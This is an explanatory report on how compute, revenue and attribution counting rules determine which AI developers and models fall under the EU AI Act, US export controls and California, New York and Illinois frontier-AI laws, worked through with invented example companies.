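# How counting rules decide what counts toward AI governance commitments

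## What a counting rule does in an AI commitment

AI governance commitments are laws, voluntary pledges and proposed agreements under which governments and companies take on limits and duties in developing AI. Many depend on a number, such as the computation that went into a model, the chips in a data centre or the money a company spends on safety. A counting rule is an agreed definition of what that number includes, its unit, the actor it covers and the period it covers, so two different rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same company.

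Larkfield AI, an invented company, sells access to one large language model in California, New York and the EU. Last year it trained the model for ninety days on 31,200 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The training run took about 1.2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (12 followed by 25 zeros) and cost about $135 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. Larkfield's revenue that year was $90 million.

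New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, has defined the developers with the heaviest duties in two ways. In the version first signed, according to a legal note on JD Supra, a "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models. Larkfield meets this definition. An amendment then replaced that test with gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Larkfield's revenue is $410 million below that threshold, so it keeps only the lighter duties that, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, fall on every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations. An older software firm with $3 billion in revenue that had trained a similar model on cheap computing time, for $80 million, would have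 become subject to the heaviest duties only after the amendment.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, regardless of revenue or cost. Training Larkfield's model took twelve times that many.

### Operations, chips and gifts in kind

These figures are in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chipmakers advertise, which is like kilometres per hour.

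Training compute is the number of operations used to build a model, counting only those the applicable rule includes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give one way to estimate it, which is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's examples use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 and a share of one half. With those figures, Larkfield's run used 31,200 × 7,776,000 × 989 trillion × 0.5, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations.

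US export law has a separate unit for speed, Total Processing Performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, which is the number of binary digits in each number. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to foreign data centres sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Dividing by 15,824 gives about 758 H100s. The news site TechCrunch put the figure at about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. Both figures are in H100-equivalents, which express the computing capacity of hardware of any make as the number of H100s that would supply it.

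Comparing a limit on computing speed with a limit on total operations requires a length of time. At half their peak speed, 758 H100s would need about ten months to perform 10²⁵ operations and about eight and a half years to perform 10²⁶. A data centre just under the American speed limit could therefore train a model above the European limit on total operations within a year.

An in-kind contribution is a contribution of goods, services, staff, data or computing time in place of money. Suppose Larkfield lends a university 1,000 H100s for thirty days. The loan can be counted as 720,000 chip-hours or as roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It can also be counted in dollars, as $1.44 million at the $2 rental price or $576,000 at a running cost of 80 cents an hour (also invented).

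### The six choices in any count

Whoever writes a counting rule makes six choices, some by default: what unit to use, what the total includes, whose total it is, how to value it, what period or baseline to use, and who checks it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, sorts the units a rule can count into four groups. A rule can count something about the developer (its staff), the resources used to build the model (computing operations or dollars), the model itself (its score on a test of hacking skill) or its impact (how many people use it). The report advises picking the unit that fits the rule's purpose, and using training compute only as an easy first filter because it has limited power to predict risk. It also warns against the customary measures of company size, because small firms, such as the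 Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential models. California's SB 53 nonetheless reserves its heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. In the statute's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, legislators accept that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary.

What the total includes can matter as much as the unit. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, both of which adjust a finished model through further training. A developer that has used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and then uses another 0.15 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning has crossed the 10²⁶ line without starting a new model. Export controls differ in how many chips they add together. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the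 US agency that licenses such exports, eased its licensing policy for certain chips bound for China with a TPP below 21,000, a limit that applies to each chip separately. The November rule sums the capacity of a whole data centre, or of several that share work. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users, on the ground that they pose less of a security threat.

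Attribution is the assignment of a model, chip, cost or contribution to one actor. California adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. If a conglomerate with yearly revenue of $2 billion bought control of Larkfield, the $90 million start-up would count as large. Under the November export rule, attribution depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. Larkfield's 31,200 chips amount to about 494 million TPP, 41 times the limit. If Larkfield rented them in a foreign data centre, all of that capacity would count toward the limit if its ultimate parent were in China, but none would if Larkfield were American-owned.

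Valuation matters even when a rule counts only arithmetic operations. The European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, while TPP gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. If a chip switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and runs twice as fast, its operations per second double but its TPP stays the same. When a rule counts money or gifts, the equivalent choice is what price to assign, as with the university's borrowed chips.

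A period sets when the count starts and stops. A baseline is the starting level against which a rule measures a promised change, and the choice of baseline can make the promise meaningless. Say Larkfield spent $4 million on safety in 2024 and $8 million in 2025, and now pledges to raise safety spending by half. The target is $12 million if measured from 2025 but only $6 million if measured from 2024, which the company could meet while cutting its budget by a quarter. Some commitments also require additionality, meaning that the actor would not have made the contribution without the commitment. On timing, Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can get test results only once the model is finished and user numbers only after release. A rule that counts users therefore cannot easily govern how the developer chose its training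 data.

A counting rule also needs a way to check the count. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering survey of ways to monitor AI chips, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of them has an independent technical means to verify those figures. Cloud companies' billing records already log chip-hours and could serve as a partial check, but they do not cover firms that run their own chips. Self-assessment has a poor record. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope and "widespread null compliance" followed. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. A revenue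 test is fairly easy to verify for listed companies, which publish audited accounts, and harder to verify for private ones.

### When a low count pays and when a high one does

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and subjects the actors above it to more scrutiny. How far an actor is above or below that value makes no difference. Other things being equal, California law places the same requirements on a developer at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations as on one at 9 × 10²⁶. A developer at 0.99 × 10²⁶ does not have to file any of the reports the state requires for a frontier model.

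A contribution count has no such threshold. It measures what an actor gives, as a sum ($10 million to a research fund) or as a share (a fifth of its computing time), and every extra unit adds credit. So a company benefits from a low count when the number triggers a duty and from a high count when the number measures what it gives. Most counting conventions leave enough room for a company to get a higher or lower number honestly.

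A company can act on both incentives with a single ledger entry. The Commission's guidelines let providers leave out operations spent purely on diagnosis, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). This is sensible, because counting testing toward the threshold would discourage it. But suppose Larkfield logs 0.25 × 10²⁶ of its 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations as testing. Under a 10²⁶ threshold with the same exclusion, its training compute falls to 0.95 × 10²⁶ and the duty no longer applies. The company can also announce that 21 per cent of its computing time went to safety. An auditor who looked only at the threshold, or only at the pledge, would miss one of these two effects.

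The pattern has exceptions. A company that promises a fifth of its computing time to safety benefits from a low count of its total computing time as well as a high count of the time spent on safety. A government may understate its first contribution if it expects that figure to become the baseline for the next one. It is hard to know how much companies skew their counts in practice while the only figures are their own.

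### Which counts have legal force

An actor that miscounts may face a fine, lose a licence or suffer nothing worse than bad press, depending on the kind of instrument.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law, with fines available since August 2026 | Training operations (10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk) |
| US state laws (California SB 53, New York RAISE Act) | Binding state law; New York's from January 2027 | Training operations (10²⁶), then yearly revenue ($500 million) |
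| US export rules | Binding federal regulation | Chip speed in TPP, singly or summed over data centres |
| Company pledges | Voluntary | Money, staff or computing time, on the company's own definition |
| UN proposals | Not binding unless states adopt them in a binding form | Mainly contributions, in money or in kind |
| Draft treaties | Proposals only | Training operations or chips, often with a cap |

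A binding law may rely on a counting method that is not binding. The AI Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold, but the instructions for counting toward it are in the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind providers. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. A provider may therefore use another method, but it risks a fine and a lawsuit.

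A number can also stay in use after the instrument that introduced it loses force. The American figure of 10²⁶ appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. That order lost its force in January 2025, but California and New York have since written the same figure into statute. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The November export rule is an "interim final rule", an American form of regulation that binds at once while the agency still collects comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

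A pledge can gain legal force indirectly. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, with civil penalties for violations. If a company writes a count into that framework, the state can enforce it. The same sentence in a press release would not be enforceable under that provision.

International commitments on compute are much further from enforcement. Ansari places the proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. A proposal by Ramiah and colleagues would build a cap on training operations into the chips, which would halt at a set total. This would require tamper-proof meters on the chips, which do not yet exist at the standard a treaty would need. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years to get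 enough of the new chips into use.

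## Counting the computation used to train a model

An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explains how to count training compute. A provider, the company that puts a model on the EU market, needs the count for two thresholds. The first, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose", meaning able to do a wide range of tasks. The second, 10²⁵ FLOP, is the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model has a separate threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

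The Commission set the 10²³ figure, which does not appear in the Act. An earlier working paper proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). To meet the criterion, a model must also be able to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. Meeting both conditions is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations meets both, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

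### What the total includes

The annex defines training compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10²³ threshold, a provider counts the computation "directly contributing to parameter updates" (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). For the 10²⁵ threshold, it counts cumulative compute, meaning all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Act's preamble gives as examples pre-training (the long initial run on a large body of data), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

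Synthetic data are training examples that a model has produced. Providers must count the computation spent generating them unless the data are publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100. A provider that builds a model by merging two existing sets of parameters, or by starting from an older set, also counts the computation used to train those parameters.

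Apart from the testing already mentioned, the Commission lets providers leave out:

- exploratory research that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data;
- the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which one model learns from another's outputs;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training;
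- generation of synthetic data that anyone can access, because nobody may be able to tell them from other public data;
- recomputation of activations, which are intermediate results that a chip discards to save memory and then works out again.

The Commission treats all of a provider's work on a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model, so the count continues after release. The provider has to estimate the total before pre-training begins. If it can foresee passing 10²⁵, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it calculated it. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep monitoring the total.

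Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴, the true total could therefore be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

### Estimating from the size of the model

A language model learns by repeating two steps. In the forward pass it reads a token (a word or part of a word) and predicts the next one. In the backward pass the training software works out how to adjust each parameter so that the prediction improves. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and a backward pass about four, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for every token:

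C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission applies the formula to a language model it calls Model A, which has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The result is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is about three quarters of the general-purpose threshold and less than a hundredth of the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk. Training on another 1.1 trillion tokens would take Model A past 10²³ FLOP.

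Model C in the same annex has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many. But it trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its total compute is 1.3 × 10²³, which is above the threshold. The Commission says an advantage of counting compute is that one number reflects both model size and the amount of data.

The formula ignores the extra work a model does to relate distant parts of a long text. This omission has been small for most models so far. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that did about 5 per cent of its training on very long texts. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6 per cent. They warn that developers would need the detailed calculation if most training moved to texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

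### Estimating from chip time

The other method is the one behind Larkfield's figure:

C = N × L × H × U

The computation is estimated by multiplying the number of chips (N), the seconds each is used (L), their peak speed (H) and their utilisation (U), which is the share of peak speed they achieve. The Commission's Model H took 370,000 hours of H100 time, or 1.33 billion seconds. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, the total is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP (the annex gives 6.5 × 10²³). This is well above the general-purpose threshold and about 7 per cent of the systemic-risk threshold.

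This result looks high for a model with one billion parameters. By the size formula, Model H would have needed about 110 trillion training tokens to use that much computation, three times the largest training set listed for any other model in the annex. Perhaps the chips ran far below half speed, or the logged hours included other work. The annex has no second estimate for Model H to check the result against.

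The 50 per cent is the Commission's assumption. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The table shows three totals recalculated across that range. Model B is an image generator from the annex. Training it took 200,000 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, with an assumed peak of 300 trillion operations per second.

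| Utilisation | Model B | Model H | Larkfield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 8.6 × 10²² | 5.3 × 10²³ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 60% | 1.3 × 10²³ | 7.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

Model B falls below 10²³ if utilisation was under 46 per cent. Larkfield's model falls below California and New York's 10²⁶ threshold if utilisation was under 42 per cent, though it stays far above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold throughout. A developer can measure its own utilisation once training is under way, so the uncertainty is greatest for outsiders and for estimates made before training starts.

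Chip time also includes work that the annex excludes. If chips recompute all their activations, they repeat the forward pass and perform eight operations per parameter per token, of which only six count. A developer that based its utilisation figure on all eight would overstate its total by a third. Training a reward model on the same cluster causes a similar problem. Erben and colleagues advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques, because chip logs cannot be used to separate processes that share a chip, but the Commission's list excludes several.

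They still prefer chip time as the main method because it is simple and reveals less about how a company trains its models, but they would have providers report both estimates. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 pairs, all for models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate both. A gap of that size exceeds the Commission's 30 per cent margin if the provider reports the lower figure, but not if it reports the higher one. The sample leaves out the companies that disclose least, so it may not show how well the methods agree for their models.

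Erben and colleagues propose averaging the two estimates to get a single number, though their main text calls for the geometric mean and their annex for the harmonic mean. The choice rarely matters, but it can determine whether a model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. If one method gives 0.72 × 10²⁵ and the other twice that, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, while the harmonic mean is 0.96 × 10²⁵, which is under it.

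### The disputed items

Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider should count a piece of work if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. For several items, this test and the Commission's annex lead to different results.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 13 trillion tokens, 1.2 trillion of them synthetic. The size formula gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ for the training, which is below 10²⁵. The developer got the synthetic tokens by having another model of the same size write 12 trillion and keeping the best tenth. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, so generating the 12 trillion tokens took 2 × 100 billion × 12 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²⁴. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. If only the tokens the developer kept counted, the total would be 8.0 × 10²⁴. If the developer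 had used public synthetic data instead, the total would be 7.8 × 10²⁴, although the finished model might be identical.

Erben and colleagues would not count the computation used to generate any synthetic data that another developer could reuse. They argue that such data resembles any other dataset, and that an auditor would struggle to find out which model generated it or how many outputs were discarded. They also see no reason to distinguish between a company that generates its data and one that buys it. These are good practical arguments, but as Erben and colleagues concede, the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count, so the Commission had little room to leave it out.

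Erben and colleagues agree with the annex that computation spent on failed and exploratory runs should not count. They regard abandoned experiments as contributions to general knowledge, much like the published research that every developer draws on. In practice, it is hard to decide where an experiment ends. If a provider generates a batch of synthetic data and discards 90 per cent of it, the discarded part counts, but if it discards the whole batch as a failed experiment, none of it does. Likewise, a failed training run should not count if the company only learns from it, but the annex's rule on existing parameters would count it if the company started its next attempt from the half-trained model.

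In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the software adjusts the model towards the better ones. Producing the answers may take most of the computation. If a model writes ten tokens for each token it learns from, generation takes 20 operations per parameter and learning takes six. The size formula, applied only to the tokens the model learns from, would miss more than three quarters of the total.

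AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues report that it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, a ratio of 540 to one. They would count the search because the moves it produced depended on the program's state at that moment. The Commission's annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but its general rule for cumulative compute also supports counting the search. At the 10²³ threshold, however, a provider could argue that producing answers does not "directly" contribute to parameter updates.

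Counting the computation used after the initial training run matters more than it used to. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning took about 1 per cent of the computation behind Llama 3 405B, released in 2024. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, they cite an estimate of about 20 per cent for all training after the initial run. They add that they would not have predicted this a year earlier and that most companies don't publish how much computation they use at each stage.

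**Models that use only some of their parameters.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The size formula, 6 × P × D, gives 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations if P includes all the parameters and 3.6 × 10²⁴ if it includes only the active ones. Erben and colleagues would count only the active parameters, because the chips perform operations only for those. The Commission's method gives the same result. It offers the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and has providers of other models multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

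The disagreement is sharper over models assembled from models that are already trained. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ operations, into one mixture of experts. Under the annex, the developer must add up the computation used for all ten, which gives 10²⁶ operations. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, because they think joining models mostly combines abilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could hide computation by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they know of no one doing this.

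The training total excludes the computation used to run the model afterward, which developers call inference. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons through 100,000 tokens, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁶. The added reasoning may make the answer much better, but it doesn't change the model's training compute. A training run of 10²⁵ operations uses as much computation as about 500 million of these longer answers.

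*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. Ansari argues that a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once may need only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. A company could then stay below both the EU and US thresholds and make up the difference with more computation at inference. He offers the hundredfold saving as an illustration and reports no measured case. It is well established that inference computation can substitute for training computation, and Erben and colleagues also accept this.

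They reply that the customer often decides how much computation to use for an answer, so a rule for developers is the wrong place to count it. That is reasonable where the customer does decide, but less convincing where the developer runs the model on its own servers and sets the length of reasoning. If a developer uses the same techniques during training to produce material the model learns from, both the study and the annex do count that computation.

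### Checking a figure that the developer supplies

Regulators cannot independently check the figure a company declares. Ansari notes in his hardware survey that they also cannot confirm that the company has declared every relevant run, or that it has not split one run across several places.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator start by asking for both estimates, add a third based on electricity use, and investigate if they differ widely. The check takes little effort, and they think the Commission already has the power to demand the information. But the check is coarse. Because estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, they would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. A company that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and declared 0.9 × 10²⁵ would fall well below that threshold, with a gap of about 3.3 times. A company that invented its inputs with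 some care could also make all the estimates agree.

Besides logging chip-hours, cloud companies could help show what the chips were doing. According to Ansari, software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. The obstacles for the EU are mostly legal. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Some developers also belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

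A regulator could also use a model's performance to check the compute its developer declared. Larger training runs tend to produce better results in a fairly regular way, so a model that does unusually well for its declared compute would merit a closer look. But an honest company with a more efficient method would look just like a dishonest one. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of information about a run that a company never declared.

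Any international agreement would need a shared way to tell training from other work on the same chips. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would start with public computing clusters, which could publish measurements that separate training, inference and non-AI computing. Because participation would be voluntary, this would not catch cheating, but it could give negotiators a common baseline before tamper-proof chips exist.

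### Whether the count still tracks capability

Regulators count training compute because they expect it to indicate what a model can do. The evidence for this is strongest for pre-training. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models, where those trained with more compute tended to predict the next word better. Compute is less closely linked to useful abilities. They find that it correlates weakly with average scores across many tests and does not reliably predict the score on any single test.

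A small amount of additional training can also produce large gains. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model of 1.3 billion parameters on synthetic mathematics problems. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, rose from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent more computation. Earlier models had needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80 per cent. The test is narrow, and the study notes that small models still lack the flexibility of large ones across subjects. But a regulator looking only at training compute would hardly have noticed the improvement.

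Critics draw different conclusions from such results. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to support a threshold, because smaller models often outperform larger ones. The Commission asked in its consultation whether training compute is currently the best metric of generality and capability. In its *GPAI Consultation* response, FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, answered "No" and preferred weighing several criteria, as the Act already does for systemic risk. Ansari makes the strongest factual criticism, calling the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", but he would keep thresholds as a "pre-screen".

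In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which compares compute with the alternatives. Test scores measure ability more directly, but a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose. Training cost is intuitive (roughly $7 million for 10²⁵ operations, by one estimate), but the price of computation keeps falling and people disagree about whether to include salaries. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and at little expense.

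How well this defence works depends on the direction of the error. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the provider can present evidence that its abilities do not match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can release it from the extra duties. The provider bears the burden of proof and must meet the duties in the meantime, but the mistake can be corrected. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the count gives no one a reason to examine it. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, a power Erben and colleagues rely on in their answer to Hooker, but it must first learn about the model some other way.

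Both errors have become more likely. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, that many models had probably passed 10²⁵ and that DeepSeek had shown frontier abilities were possible with less computation. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, which would reduce the number of models above it but still miss capable models below it. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10²⁵, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

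## Deciding which companies are covered

Training compute is measured for each model, but companies must file the reports or pay the fines, so a rule has to link each model to a company. This is difficult when one company trains a model, another trains it further and a third sells the result.

The EU AI Act places the duty on the "provider". According to the European Commission's guidelines, this is whoever develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever the provider is based. A bank that pays a contractor to build a model and then releases it is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator.

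A licence clause can shift the duty to another company. Suppose a developer in Brazil supplies a model to a software firm in India, which builds it into a product that it sells in France. The Brazilian developer is the provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer. If its licence had clearly excluded use in the EU, the Indian firm would be the provider instead.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

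Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. According to the Act's preamble, this can produce a new model, but the preamble includes no test for when it does. The Commission considers a company that modifies a model to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change in the guidelines is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

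Larkfield's model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so a company that modifies it becomes a provider if the modification takes more than 4 × 10²⁵. Suppose Corvane Health, an invented medical-software company, licenses the model and trains it on clinical records. Corvane becomes a provider if this extra training takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but not if it takes 3 × 10²⁵. At Larkfield's prices, the larger job would cost about $56 million and the smaller about $34 million. Even the smaller job uses three times the computation at which the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch poses systemic risk.

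A new provider's duties depend on the original model. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original carries systemic risk, as Larkfield's does, the modified version is presumed to carry it too. Corvane would then have to notify the Commission and take on all the duties to assess and reduce risk.

The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed for a modification grows with the size of the model. Training on a given set of data takes ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many parameters. With a fixed threshold, a light change to a large model could count while a thorough reworking of a small one might not. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the one-third threshold at present, and says in its *General FAQ* that it expects modifiers to become providers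 "only in exceptional circumstances".

A modifier may not know how much computation the original took. If it cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model carries systemic risk;
- about 3.3 × 10²² operations if it does not.

These fallback values can be much lower than a third of the original model's actual training compute. For Larkfield's model, the fallback is twelve times lower. A modification using 6 × 10²⁴ operations would be well below the threshold if Corvane knew Larkfield's total, but it would make Corvane the provider of a systemic-risk model if Corvane had no way to work that total out. For an ordinary model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the fallback is sixty times lower than the true third. Modifiers therefore have good reason to get the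 figure from their supplier, but the supplier loses nothing under this rule by withholding it.

The one-third rule also has gaps. Three unrelated companies could each add 3 × 10²⁵ operations to Larkfield's model in turn, and none would exceed a third even though the total would be 9 × 10²⁵. The guidelines don't provide for adding up changes by different companies. A modification below the one-third threshold can also have a large effect, as it did in the fine-tuning experiment on mathematics problems. The Commission could still treat a company that makes such a modification as a provider, because the threshold is only an indicator and the underlying test is significant change.

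It can also be unclear who modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without handing over its parameters. The Commission would decide such cases individually and regards control of the parameters as an important factor. If Larkfield kept the parameters on its own servers, the extra training might count as Larkfield's own and so be added to the total for its model.

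### Distilled models

A company can also benefit from another's model without modifying it, by distilling that "parent" model into a new "student" model. Under the annex, the student's provider leaves out the parent's training compute but counts the operations used to generate the parent's outputs, unless the provider makes those outputs public.

Suppose Tamarind, an invented developer in Singapore, trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the size formula. A parent model with 300 billion parameters generated 3 trillion of those tokens, which took another 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The student's total is therefore 3.6 × 10²⁴, about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. Training the parent took 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If those counted too, the student's total would be more than six times the threshold.

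If Tamarind instead builds the student by trimming the parent's parameters and training what remains, the parent's 6 × 10²⁵ operations would count, because the student starts from existing parameters. Two students with similar abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one started from random parameters and the other from a trimmed copy of its parent.

The rules are less clear when a company distils its own model. The guidelines mention that distillation makes a model's boundaries hard to draw. Since a provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model, a regulator could treat the student as a later version of the parent, with the parent's duties. But a provider could point to the exclusion of the parent's computation and argue that the student is a separate model below the threshold. The question matters a lot to companies that release a small,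 cheap version alongside each large model.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions. *California SB 53* (2025) came first. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act drops its original cost test and adopts California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

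The table compares the enacted texts, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Counts toward the total | Same | Same |
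| Whose computation | The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much | Same | No separate test of the developer's own use |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| Affiliates | Their revenue counts | Same | Same |
| Exemptions | None for universities | Academic research at the state's universities; the Empire AI research consortium | None for universities |
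| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

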